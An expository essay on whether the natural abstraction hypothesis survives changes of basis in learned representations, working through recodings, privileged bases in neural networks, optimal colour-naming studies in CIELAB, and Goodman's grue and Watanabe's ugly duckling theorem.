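# Whether natural abstractions in learned representations depend on the choice of basis

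## What natural abstractions, bases and recodings are

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that very different minds and machines that have to deal with the same world will sort it into roughly the same categories. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend), proposed it. Much of the evidence for and against it now comes from artificial neural networks, because researchers can record everything that happens inside one. These records are lists of numbers, and the same information can be written as lists of numbers in many ways. Whether two networks share a category may therefore depend on how someone chose to write the numbers.

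A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a system uses to encode an input at some stage of its processing. Suppose a toy network encodes pictures of fruit with two units. The first unit's number rises with the redness of the fruit, and the second's rises with its size. A cherry is encoded as (5, 0), a melon as (0, 5) and an apple as (3, 4). We can plot these as points on a sheet of paper, where the two numbers are positions along two axes. A set of axes is a basis, and the basis with one axis per unit is the network's native basis. We can also turn the axes while leaving the points where they are. If we turn them clockwise by about 53 degrees, the cherry's coordinates become (3, 4), the melon's (−4, 3) and the apple's (−1.4, 4.8). The first number is now 0.6 times redness minus 0.8 times size, a property we have no word for. No information is lost, because the old pair of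 numbers can be calculated from the new one.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) face the same problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* when they try to define a feature, a property of the input that a model encodes, often as a direction in its representation. To them, "cat" and "car" seem like two features, while "cat+car" and "cat−car" seem like mixtures. But either pair can be computed from the other, and the arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer the first.

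### The hypothesis and its three claims

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits the hypothesis into three claims. One is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system has. A gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he gives the example of a water bottle, which contains roughly a mole of particles but whose position takes about six numbers to state (a few more if the lid can open).

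Wentworth's next claim, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. His last claim, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. He has stated this claim more and less strongly. In his 2021 post he says the summaries are "exactly" the concepts that humans typically use, while in his slides for the Topos Institute he says that most human concepts work this way. He regards the claims about the world and about human concepts as empirical, and convergence as a more mathematical claim that one would hope to prove with theorems.

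Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, separate the claim that small summaries exist from the claim that many cognitive systems adopt them. One could be true without the other. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* accepts that systems sometimes converge but attributes this almost entirely to similarities between the systems themselves. It also allows that the universe might have an objectively correct set of abstractions that many agents never adopt. For example, general relativity may be the right way to think about gravity, but an agent whose goals require only Newtonian mechanics can do without it.

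None of the three claims mentions axes. Two people could measure a gear's angle in different units or from different starting marks, and it would be odd to say that they had different concepts of the gear. "Approximately the same summaries" can therefore be read weakly, to mean that each system's summary translates into the other's, or strongly, to mean that the systems also represent it along the same axes. Wentworth's later theory uses the weak reading. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can express its hidden variables in terms of another's. Even the weak reading could fail, because a system can perform well without using a legible code. Wentworth notes in the AXRP interview that an optimal system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs, and hold what looks like noise in between. He expects real systems to be more orderly than that because of some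 further pressure towards strategies that still work when the data change a little.

### The ladder of recodings

A recoding is any reversible change of the coordinates in which a representation is written, and an invariant is a property that a given class of recodings leaves unchanged. The classes can be roughly ordered by how much they change, from hardly anything to almost everything.

| Recoding | Effect on the vector x | One thing it preserves | One thing it destroys |
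|---|---|---|---|
| Permuting axes | reorders the entries | every distance between points | the numbering of the units |
| Rescaling axes unequally | multiplies each entry by its own non-zero factor | which entries are zero | the order of distances |
| Rotating | x → Qx, where QᵀQ = I | every distance between points | sparsity along the axes |
| General affine map | x → Ax + b, with A invertible | straight lines and flat boundaries | distances and angles |
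| Arbitrary smooth reversible map | x → f(x) | which inputs have different codes | straight lines |

A vector is sparse when most of its entries are zero. In the native basis, one of the cherry's two entries is zero, and after the rotation neither is. The rotation does not change the distances between the fruits. In both bases, the apple is √10 (about 3.2) from the melon and √20 (about 4.5) from the cherry. Someone who sorted the three fruits into two groups by distance would put the apple with the melon in either basis.

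Rescaling an axis, by contrast, keeps the zeros in place but can change the groups. Doubling the redness axis moves the cherry to (10, 0) and the apple to (6, 4), while the melon stays at (0, 5). The apple is now √32 (about 5.7) from the cherry and √37 (about 6.1) from the melon, so it moves from the melon's group to the cherry's. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proves that rotation, shifts of the origin and uniform scaling do not change measures that use only the order of similarities, but unequal scaling can.

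The narrower classes of change are not all nested. Permuting the axes is an orthogonal transformation, a class that covers rotations and reflections, but rescaling the axes unequally is not. Linear and affine maps are the first classes broad enough to include all of these changes as special cases, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) sets out. An affine map may squash a round cluster into a thin ellipse, but if a flat boundary separated cherries from melons before, some flat boundary still does. A smooth reversible map may not preserve this separation. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x, y + x²) can be undone by subtracting x² again. It sends (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), which lie on a straight line, to (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the middle point no longer lies between the other two.

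Researchers disagree about which changes of basis to ignore when comparing two networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) attributes to Raghu and co-workers the argument that a similarity measure should ignore every invertible linear map, because such a map does not appear to change how the network operates. Kornblith and colleagues answer that a measure that does this discards the scale of each direction, so it gives the same score to networks that agree only in their largest directions of variation and to networks that agree only in their smallest. Also, if a layer has at least as many units as the data set has inputs, a linear map can generally rearrange the points in any way, so the measure returns the same result whatever the network has learned.

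The usual compromise has become to ignore rotations. Let R and R′ be two tables with a row for each input and a column for each unit. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) defines a similarity measure m as rotation-invariant if m(R, R′) = m(RQ, R′Q′) for all orthogonal matrices Q and Q′. Such a measure gives no information about individual axes, because its value stays the same when they are rotated. Testing whether the axes matter requires an axis-sensitive measure, whose score changes when one of the two representations is rotated, and *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) argues for building one for this reason.

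### Four things on which a category may depend

A category could depend on the observer in at least four ways, and only one of them involves the choice of basis. Critics of the hypothesis often object that categories depend on the observer, but this objection does not distinguish between the four.

A category may depend on the axes. For example, the rule "a fruit belongs here if its first number exceeds 4" selects the cherry in the native basis and nothing in the rotated one.

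How objects group together may depend on the distance measure. Rescaling an axis looks like a change of units, but it belongs here rather than with the choice of axes. Doubling the redness axis and then applying the ordinary distance formula is the same as leaving the axis alone and counting squared differences in redness four times. The apple moved because we chose to give redness this extra weight. If we double the axis but also halve differences in redness inside the formula, no comparison changes and the apple stays with the melon.

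Which abstractions a system forms may depend on the variables it observes. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two hypothetical systems that differ only in that one sees through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. The first may form a category "blue", but the second will not. The two cameras' images are not recodings of each other, because many colours give the same grey and so the colour cannot be recovered from it.

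Finally, it may depend on the purpose served. The same essay describes a grid of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white, which an agent can flip one at a time. Two agents see this grid in the same coordinates but have different goals. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, and the other for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the inner square. If both are limited to short programs, the first will probably form the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle".

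Strictly, then, "basis-dependent" refers only to the axes, but in practice the debate moves between all four. *The conversation*, an exchange between Soto and Wentworth, begins with the worry that natural abstractions depend on one's goals and ends with the point that they depend on one's sensory receptors, and possibly on goals too. The shift matters because a defender of the hypothesis need not treat these cases alike. A reply printed under *Abstractions are not Natural* treats differences in sensors as a minor problem, since humans cannot see infrared or microwaves but formed useful concepts of both as their abilities grew. It treats differences in purpose as more serious. It concedes that if systems with different goals failed to converge, this would be among the most canonical ways to falsify the hypothesis, provided that the goals reward fairly general abilities and the systems have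 acquired them. The reply does not discuss axes, and a network with perfectly arbitrary axes would not contradict anything in it.

### Privileged bases

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, describe a network whose axes are arbitrary in this way. It is a two-layer linear network that computes f(x) = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and W₁x is the representation in the middle. If a matrix O rotates that representation and the second layer first undoes the rotation, the network computes W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which equals W₂W₁x. The output is the same for every input, although each unit in the middle now carries a different mixture of the inputs. Elhage and colleagues use the same argument for word embeddings (vectors that stand for words), with any invertible matrix in place of a rotation.

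But most networks also apply an activation function to each unit separately, and then the argument fails. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero. In the native basis, it leaves the melon, (0, 5), unchanged. In the rotated basis the melon is (−4, 3), which ReLU turns into (0, 3), and rotating the axes back gives (2.4, 1.8), a smallish fruit with some red in it. Permuting the units or multiplying one of them by a positive number doesn't cause this problem, because ReLU commutes with both operations. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) argues that applying the function to each unit separately is why activations tend to gather along or against the native axes.

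Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when something about the architecture makes its directions special and so makes features more likely to line up with them. By this standard, the units of image networks form a privileged basis, as do those in the feed-forward layers of transformers, the architecture of most language models. Word embeddings have no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues say the same of the residual stream, the running vector to which each transformer layer adds its output, but that classification has since been challenged. They add that features often fail to line up even with a privileged basis.

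For testing, it is therefore more useful to define a privileged basis by outcome, as one whose axes carry more meaning, or recur more across systems, than randomly rotated axes do. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that these are two separate claims. Recurrence means that independently trained networks, or a network and a brain, arrive at similar axes, which one can check without knowing what the axes mean. Content means that an axis lines up with an interpretable property such as sentiment or grammatical number, so testing it requires an outside list of properties. An axis might recur in every network that learns from the same text without matching any property anyone can name, while another might track sentiment in only one network. Rotation can test both claims because it preserves every pairwise distance,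 so if the match with another network or with a property gets worse, the loss must come from the change of axes.

Uniqueness alone is a weaker property than either. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most and ranks them. This picks out one basis for almost any data set, whether or not those directions are useful for the network's task. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) distinguishes axes that are only unique and identifiable from axes that also follow the structure of the training objective.

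Recurring axes would support the strong reading of convergence, and axes with interpretable content would support human-compatibility. But a natural category need not correspond to an axis. It may be a cluster, a region with a flat boundary, or a distinction that the code preserves somewhere, and each of these survives a different set of coordinate changes. For any category proposed as natural, we should therefore ask which recodings preserve it.

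## How the choice of colour space changes colour categories

Three numbers can specify any ordinary colour, and there are several standard ways to choose them. Field researchers have recorded where speakers of more than a hundred languages place the boundaries between their colour words. If red and green are natural categories, a reasonable method for grouping similar colours should find something like them, but the groups it finds depend on which three numbers it uses.

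### Three ways to write a colour

A digital image usually stores each pixel as an RGB triple, which sets how strongly the screen's red, green and blue lights shine. Engineers compress the bright end of the scale because the eye is better at telling dark shades apart, so the stored numbers are not proportional to the light. The screen reverses the compression before it shows the image. In the common sRGB standard, a grey with a quarter of the light of white has the stored value 0.54 in each channel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the compression is nonlinear, but it acts on each channel separately and keeps the values in each channel in the same order.

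The retina has three kinds of cone cell, most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths, so we can also write a colour as the amount of light each kind absorbs. These amounts are weighted sums of the screen's three lights, so a 3×3 matrix turns one triple into the other. The long- and medium-wavelength cones are sensitive to heavily overlapping ranges, so their values tend to rise and fall together. This linear step therefore squeezes the colours into a narrow band, which a rotation would not do.

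The International Commission on Illumination designed a third system, CIELAB, so that equal distances would roughly match equally noticeable differences. It starts from three numbers X, Y and Z, which are very nearly a linear recoding of the cone responses, and divides each by its value for white (Xₙ, Yₙ, Zₙ):

L* = 116 f(Y/Yₙ) − 16
a* = 500 [f(X/Xₙ) − f(Y/Yₙ)]
b* = 200 [f(Y/Yₙ) − f(Z/Zₙ)]

Here f is the cube root, except for very dark colours, where it is a straight line. L* measures lightness from 0 to 100, a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. The function f is the only nonlinear step between the cone responses and CIELAB, but it changes which colours are closest to each other. By light intensity, the grey above is closer to black (0.25 away) than to white (0.75 away), but its L* is about 57, so in CIELAB it is closer to white. The screen's pure green is equally far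 from yellow and cyan in RGB, but in CIELAB it is about 66 units from yellow and 105 from cyan.

### What each method of grouping ignores

A common method for grouping points, k-means, looks for the division into k clusters that minimises

J = Σₖ Σ_{x in cluster k} ‖x − μₖ‖²,

where μₖ is the mean of cluster k. Take four points at (0, 0), (0, 3), (4, 0) and (4, 3), the corners of a rectangle, and divide them into two clusters. If we split them by the first coordinate, the means are (0, 1.5) and (4, 1.5). Each point is 1.5 from its mean, so the cost is 4 × 2.25 = 9. If we split them by the second coordinate, each point is 2 from its mean and the cost is 16. Every other split costs more than 16, so k-means chooses the first coordinate. Now double the second coordinate. Splitting by the first coordinate costs 4 × 9 = 36, while splitting by the second still costs 16, so the clusters flip.

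Rotating the original rectangle doesn't change J, because J depends only on distances. Uniform scaling multiplies J by the same factor for every clustering, so their order stays the same. But stretching one axis more than another can change which clustering has the lowest J, and therefore the result of k-means.

A Gaussian mixture model finds the same colour categories after an invertible affine change of colour space, x → Ax + b, if each cluster may be an ellipsoid of any shape and orientation. The model treats the data as coming from several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The map changes these to Aμ + b and AΣAᵀ, and divides the density at every point by |det A|. Because this factor is the same for every possible fit, the best fit before the map corresponds to the best fit after it, and each point belongs to each cloud with the same probability as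 before. The guarantee fails if the modeller allows only round clouds, or only ellipsoids aligned with the axes. In practice, it can also fail when the software starts from a k-means solution or adds a fixed amount to each covariance for stability.

Decision trees tolerate a different change of coordinates: stretching each axis by any increasing function. An ordinary tree sorts examples into given classes through a series of tests, such as whether the second coordinate is greater than 3. Each test uses only the order of values along one axis, so after stretching, the tree can still separate the training examples in the same way, although a new example close to a threshold may change sides. Rotation does affect the tree, because a cut that was parallel to an axis becomes slanted, and the tree then needs a staircase of small cuts to approximate it.

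A tree can find the same groups in stored RGB values as in the amounts of red, green and blue light, but not in cone responses, which mix the three channels. A full Gaussian mixture gives the same groups for the amounts of light as for cone responses, while k-means may not. None of the three methods is guaranteed to give the same groups in CIELAB as in cone responses.

Some definitions instead treat a category as a peak in the density of observations. A linear map moves the peaks with the points, but a nonlinear map y = g(x) spreads the points out more in some places than in others. The new density at y is the old density at x divided by |g′(x)|. Suppose x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we record y = eˣ. The old peak at x = 0 maps to y = 1, but the density of y is highest at about 0.37, which corresponds to x = −1. The number of peaks can also change. If the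 bell curve has a standard deviation of 2 and we record 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which squeezes both tails, the new density has two peaks, with a dip where the single peak used to be.

### How well languages divide colour space

Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued in 1969 that languages draw their basic colour categories from a common set of eleven and acquire them in a roughly fixed order. Black and white come first, followed by red, then green and yellow, then blue, and later brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. The World Color Survey collected data on 110 unwritten languages from 45 families. *Towards More Realistic Modeling of Linguistic Color Categorization* (Correia and Ocelák, 2019) describes the survey's design. On average, 24 speakers of each language named 330 standard colour chips, one at a time, in a fixed random order. Of these, 320 cover 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each at the highest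 saturation available, and the other ten run from white to black.

Regier, Kay and Khetarpal (2007), in *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space*, proposed that languages divide these chips so that colours with the same name are similar and colours with different names are not. Jraissati and Douven (2017), in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, set out the calculation. The similarity of two chips is sim = exp(−0.001 d²), where d is their distance in CIELAB. The well-formedness W of a naming system is the sum of sim over all pairs with the same name, plus the sum of 1 − sim over all pairs with different names. Giving two chips the same name therefore adds more to W than giving them different names only if they are less than about 26 units apart. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* identifies this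 as correlation clustering, a known technique.

Rotating the axes of CIELAB does not change W, but scaling them all equally can, because the constant 0.001 sets which distances count as close. Uniform scaling does not affect k-means.

For each number of categories from three to six, Regier and colleagues had a computer start from 20 random divisions of the chips and reassign chips one by one until W stopped rising. The best results resembled the naming systems of many of the surveyed languages. They then shifted each real system around the hue circle, one column of chips at a time. These shifts, which they called rotations, are not changes of basis, because they move the names over the colours and leave the coordinates unchanged. Shifting a system can change its score because CIELAB is lumpy, with the most saturated reds and yellows sticking out and the blues and greens forming hollows. If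 the space were perfectly round, every shifted system would score the same. Most languages scored highest unshifted. Jraissati and Douven repeated the test on the fifteen surveyed languages with six colour terms and found that thirteen peaked at their real position and a fourteenth peaked one column away.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, replaced W with a model of communication. A speaker who has a chip in mind is a little uncertain about its exact colour, so the model represents the meaning M as a round Gaussian cloud in CIELAB, centred on the chip, with a standard deviation of 8 units. The speaker chooses a word W (no relation to well-formedness), from which the listener reconstructs a cloud over the possible colours U. An efficient language minimises

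F = I(M; W) − β I(W; U),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable carries about another. I(M; W) measures the complexity of the vocabulary and I(W; U) its accuracy, while β sets how much accuracy is worth. A language with a single colour word would score zero on both.

The languages came close to the theoretical optimum, with β just above 1 (about 1.03). Zaslavsky and colleagues also built 39 shifted variants of each language. 93% of the languages achieved a better trade-off than all of their own variants, and the other 7% beat most of theirs. The model also predicted that categories have soft edges and that speakers disagree about some regions, which W cannot predict. On a measure of mismatch that takes these soft edges into account (0 is a perfect match), the model scored 0.18. An adapted version of Regier, Kemp and Kay's rival 2015 model of communication, which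 measures complexity by the number of words, scored 0.47. When the comparison used only the most common name for each chip, the two models scored almost the same, at 0.31 and 0.32. The model's main failure was that yellow emerges as the first category, whereas languages with few colour terms have no dominant yellow category.

These figures also depend on how often people need to talk about each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated this from the naming data and guarded against overfitting by testing on languages they had left out. When they instead assumed that all chips come up equally often, the mismatch rose from 0.18 to 0.39. Gibson and co-workers argued in 2017 that such needs shape colour naming, and Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues replied in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) that perception matters too.

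The clouds in this theory are round only in CIELAB, and its predictions depend on that choice of space. Mutual information does not change under any reversible recoding, so we can translate the colours into RGB and get the same results, as long as we carry the clouds along, distorted. If we instead draw new round clouds in RGB, we have a different theory with different predictions. Zaslavsky and colleagues note that the structure of the meaning space is the only part of their analysis specific to colour, and everything in the model that depends on the choice of coordinates is in that part.

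### Where the fit breaks down

Regier and colleagues stopped at six categories. Jraissati and Douven applied the same criterion to eleven and compared the result with French, which has eleven basic terms. The best division they found has no red category. It splits the French "rouge" between an orange and a dark purple category and adds a cyan and a teal category that French lacks. Ten of the shifted versions of French scored higher than the real one. French also scored lower than 841 of 1,000 random divisions into eleven regions, whereas the six-term languages on average scored higher than about 654 of 1,000 random divisions into six. Changing the clustering algorithm or reweighting the two parts of W did not help. Jraissati and Douven suggest that contact between languages, common ancestry and cultural needs matter more as vocabularies grow.

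Relativists, who hold that colour categories are largely products of language and culture, can cite variation both between and within languages. In Zuni, the word for yellow also covers orange. In Berinmo, one category spans most of what English speakers call green and blue, and another includes parts of green, yellow and orange. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016) found in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* that Hadza speakers in Tanzania left many colours unnamed and agreed little on names for the rest, although the familiar categories appeared in rudimentary form when the researchers pooled individuals' word use. *Colour in Translation Data Models and Benchmarking for Cross Linguistic Colour Naming* counts the indispensable colour names in each language and reports 47 for American English, 32 for British English, 27 for French and 7 for Himba. It models the naming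 with partially rotated decision trees, whose splits need not all follow one set of axes.

Relativists also object to the survey data, arguing that Western colonial languages influenced many of the surveyed vocabularies and that the survey's procedure was itself universalist. In response to such concerns, Correia and Ocelák exclude 29 of the 110 languages, 26 of them because of borrowed colour words or similar outside influence. They also count a chip as named only if more than half of the speakers agree on its name. This rule leaves 78 of the 330 chips without a category in the median language, whereas assigning each chip its most common name leaves none. But stricter data do not always count against the universalists. Correia and Ocelák exclude Karajá because its speakers answered in a group, and Karajá fits the six-category optimum worst of the fifteen six-term languages on four of Jraissati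 and Douven's six measures. Statisticians disagree about which such measure is best, and *Comparing Distributions of Color Words* examines how the choice of method affects comparisons of this kind.

Jameson (2005), in *Culture and Cognition*, cites a finding that people with normal colour vision can also differ by up to four of the forty hue steps in where they locate a pure hue, such as a blue with no trace of green or red. That is as large as some of the shifts in the rotation test. This variation does not invalidate the test, because its naming systems are averages over speakers, but it means that the optimum is for an average observer. Jameson also reviews studies of people who lack one kind of cone. They often use colour words much as the majority does, even for colours that look alike to them. In one study, about half of the participants who had been blind from birth arranged colour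 words in roughly the same structure as sighted people. Speakers can therefore share colour words even when they do not share the perceptual space that is supposed to explain those words.

### Is the explanation circular?

The fit between human colour words and CIELAB is informative even though CIELAB was built to match human judgements of colour difference. The naming data and the data behind CIELAB come from different tasks, and the prediction could have failed, as it did for French. Douven and Gärdenfors add in *What Are Natural Concepts?* that Regier's criterion works even better in CIELUV, a related space that is more accurate for colours on screens, so the result does not depend on the details of one formula. However, both spaces approximate human perception. Comparing a perceptual space with one such as linear RGB, using the same chips and criterion, would be a stronger test of whether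 the choice of space matters.

The studies support the claim that languages with few colour terms divide colours up efficiently, given how different people perceive those colours to be. They do not show that the categories would emerge without that measure of difference. Jraissati and Douven explain that the lumps in CIELAB are usually attributed to the overlapping sensitivities of our long- and medium-wavelength cones, which make us more sensitive in the red, yellow and green region than towards blue. A system with other sensors would have lumps elsewhere, and the same argument would then predict other categories. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* proposes an explanation one stage earlier, in which contrasts between the cones are the basis for a two-way division of colours. This explanation relies less on judged similarity, but just as much on the human retina.

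The reasoning would be more circular if colour words affected the judgements behind a colour space, because some of the categories would then already be in the metric. *Categorical perception as inference under uncertainty* describes a model in which people combine an uncertain perception with what they know about the category, and reports that it accounts for effects of language on colour cognition in several languages. Douven and Gärdenfors discuss an experiment that did not require choosing a metric in advance. People learned colour names from a few examples and applied them to other colours, and their answers became the examples for the next group. Within thirteen rounds, the naming systems came to resemble those of real languages. But the participants presumably already had colour words of their own, so the experiment does not fully separate perception from language either.

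The choice of colour chips may matter too. Jraissati and Douven (2018) point out in *Delving Deeper Into Color Space* that naming studies have mostly used highly saturated colours, so little is known about how categories extend towards grey. The irregularities that favour real languages' colour categories over shifted versions of them are in the set of chips, so adding less saturated colours could change which categories are optimal.

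### Colour names in artificial agents

The case for natural categories would be much stronger if a machine with no human sense of colour arrived at human categories. The older simulations did not test this, because they built in human perception. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* reviews one, the Category Game, in which simulated agents negotiate colour names and reproduce some features of the survey data. Correia and Ocelák note that models of this kind give the agents the human just noticeable difference, the smallest difference in hue that people can detect. Their own model combines perceived similarity, a game between speakers and listeners, and how often each colour occurs in nature. They conclude that the shape of colour space cannot explain the universal tendencies on its own.

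Neural networks later replaced these hand-built agents. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) cites work in which networks developed efficient colour-naming systems by communicating with each other, and other work that produced such systems by also having each generation learn from the last. But judging efficiency still requires a measure of how bad it is to mistake one colour for another, and if the experimenter takes this measure from CIELAB, the judgement again depends on a human metric.

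Models trained on human images and text raise a different problem, since they can learn colour names directly from people. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) runs a version of Berlin and Kay's experiment on models that take both images and text. With one prompt, the model must name the colour it is shown in a single word, without compounds such as "blue-green" or modifiers such as "light" or "dark". With another, it can give any everyday description. The strict prompt makes the answers comparable with the classic data but also pushes them towards basic colour terms, so only the freer prompt can show whether a model favours those terms when it could use others. Even then, agreement with English speakers would not show that the model groups colours by similarity, because it might have learned much of the structure of colour words from language alone, as people blind from birth can.

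### Convexity and optimal design

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors has proposed a more general test for natural concepts. He represents a concept as a region in a space where distance measures dissimilarity, and requires the region to be convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. If two shades are red, for example, every shade between them must also be red. Convex regions are easier to learn and remember, and the requirement excludes contrived concepts such as Nelson Goodman's "grue" (green if examined before a certain date, otherwise blue).

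Convexity requires less of a space than W does, because it depends on straight lines but not on distances. Any affine map therefore preserves it. A category that is convex in the amounts of red, green and blue light is also convex in cone responses, but it need not be convex in CIELAB, because CIELAB's cube root turns straight lines into curves. In a space of light amounts, the straight line between two colours consists of mixtures of the two lights, so convexity requires any mixture of two red lights to be red, whereas in CIELAB it requires any colour perceptually between two reds to be red.

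Convexity is also easy to satisfy. Douven and Gärdenfors point out that if we cut colour space with any number of flat planes, every piece will be convex, but few will be natural. Assigning each colour to the nearest prototype, such as the best example of red, always yields convex regions in a Euclidean space, but it doesn't explain where the prototypes come from. It also reintroduces distances, which can change with context. If context makes one dimension more important, which Gärdenfors models by giving it more weight, the boundaries between fixed prototypes can move, although the regions stay convex.

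Douven and Gärdenfors define natural concepts as the regions of an optimally designed similarity space. A good design has few enough concepts to remember but enough to be informative. Each concept should have a prototype that represents its members well and is easy to tell from the other prototypes, and people should be able to learn the whole system from a few examples. For colour, Douven and Gärdenfors rely mainly on Regier's measure W, whose optimal divisions into three to six categories are convex and cover roughly equal portions of the chips. The researcher sets the number of categories beforehand, so W does not determine it.

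Douven and Gärdenfors anticipate the objection that the optimal way to divide colour space into categories may not be unique. In a perfectly round colour space, any optimal division could be rotated around the lightness axis to give another that is equally good. This happened in a simulation by Jäger and van Rooij, whose agents named points on a round disk and could settle on infinitely many equally good systems. Douven and Gärdenfors answer that real colour space is irregular enough to remove most of these alternatives. They accept that other similarity spaces might not be irregular enough, and that a space may have several optimal or nearly optimal divisions. They see this as partly an advantage, because it helps explain why cultures differ.

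Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, object that criteria of this kind pick out concepts that are economical for a mind (which they call cognitive sparseness) rather than divisions in the world. The concept of an orc may be as tidy and easy to learn as that of a tiger, but orcs do not exist. They also recall a worry that Gärdenfors himself raised in 1990, that people could make their favourite properties natural by choosing a suitable space. Gärdenfors limits this freedom by deriving the space from people's similarity judgements, which agree well in many domains, and by arguing that evolution would have eliminated creatures whose judgements served them badly. Scholz and Vosgerau reply that a useful way of seeing things need not match how they are, citing the contrast between colour concepts and the physical spectrum of light.

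The natural abstraction hypothesis faces a related difficulty, even setting metaphysics aside. Optimal design predicts that two systems will form the same categories if their similarity spaces have the same shape, but it gives no reason to expect systems with different sensors or training to have spaces of the same shape.

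## What survives when every recoding is allowed

The changes of colour space in the last section were mild. Engineers and vision scientists chose each formula for a practical reason, and neighbouring colours stay neighbours under all of them. Much more drastic recodings are possible, of words as well as numbers. If we allow every recoding, most of what makes one category look more natural than another disappears.

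### Grue and bleen

The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why some generalisations are supported by their instances and others are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Nelson Goodman* gives two of his examples. A piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does, but a man in a room who is a third son is not evidence that all the men in the room are third sons. The two generalisations have the same grammatical form, so that form cannot explain the difference.

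Goodman then invented a predicate that makes the problem worse. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before some future date t, or blue and not examined before t. Bleen is defined the same way with green and blue swapped. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree. But an emerald first dug up after t would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

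Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words are basic. We define "grue" using "green", "blue" and a date, and Rudolf Carnap argued along these lines that "grue" is artificial. But a community that grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words would need a date to define "green", since for them a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before t, or if it is bleen and nobody does.

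To write this as a recoding, we consider only things that are green or blue. Let e be 1 if someone examines the thing before t and 0 otherwise. Let c be 1 for green and 0 for blue, and let g be 1 for grue and 0 for bleen.

| Thing | e | c | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, examined before t | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue, examined before t | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green, not examined before t | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue, not examined before t | 0 | 0 | 1 |

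In every row, g is 1 exactly when e equals c, and c is 1 exactly when e equals g. The same rule converts (e, c) to (e, g) and (e, g) to (e, c), so neither language has a shorter definition of the other's words. A predicate's complexity therefore depends on the language used to define it. Gärdenfors's convexity requirement likewise excludes grue only after someone has chosen the space that determines which lines are straight.

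Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions. When two hypotheses conflict but have equally good records, people choose the one with the better-entrenched predicate. Goodman offered this as a description of how people choose and did not think a deeper justification was available. It gives the natural abstraction hypothesis little help, because entrenchment depends on a community's history and another system could have a different history. Richard Swinburne instead proposed testing whether we can tell that a predicate applies without knowing the date, which we can do for "green" but not for "grue". His test favours "green", but it relies on what observers like us can detect rather than on language alone.

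### The ugly duckling theorem

Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats grue as one case of a relativity that comes from logic and language, and proves a general theorem about all such cases. Another case is his 1969 ugly duckling theorem. If we measure similarity by counting shared predicates, and count every possible predicate, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

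The proof is by counting. We can treat a predicate as the set of objects it applies to. Each of the n objects is either in the set or not, so there are 2ⁿ predicates. A predicate that applies to both of two given objects can include or exclude each of the other n − 2, so there are 2ⁿ⁻² such predicates, whichever two objects we pick. By the same argument, another 2ⁿ⁻² predicates apply to neither object, so any two objects match on exactly half of all predicates.

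Suppose there are three birds: two white swans and a grey duckling. The first swan hatched before the other two birds. There are 2³ = 8 predicates.

| Applies to | One way to express it |
|---|---|
| No bird | white and not white |
| Swan 1 | hatched first |
| Swan 2 | white but did not hatch first |
| Duckling | not white |
| Swan 1 and swan 2 | white |
| Swan 1 and duckling | hatched first or not white |
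| Swan 2 and duckling | did not hatch first |
| All three | white or not white |

The swans share two predicates, "white" and the trivial one in the last row. Swan 1 and the duckling also share two, "hatched first or not white" and the trivial one. Swan 2 and the duckling share two as well.

We can call a bird "whirst" if it hatched first or is not white. "White" looks as contrived to someone who starts with "whirst" as "whirst" may look to us, because among these birds the white ones are exactly those that hatched first or are not whirst. We therefore can't exclude "whirst" just for seeming contrived. The choice between the two words affects which birds are alike. If we compare the birds only on "white" and "hatched first", the swans disagree once, while swan 1 and the duckling disagree twice. If we replace "white" with "whirst", no information is lost, but the swans disagree twice and swan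 1 and the duckling only once, which makes the swans the least similar pair.

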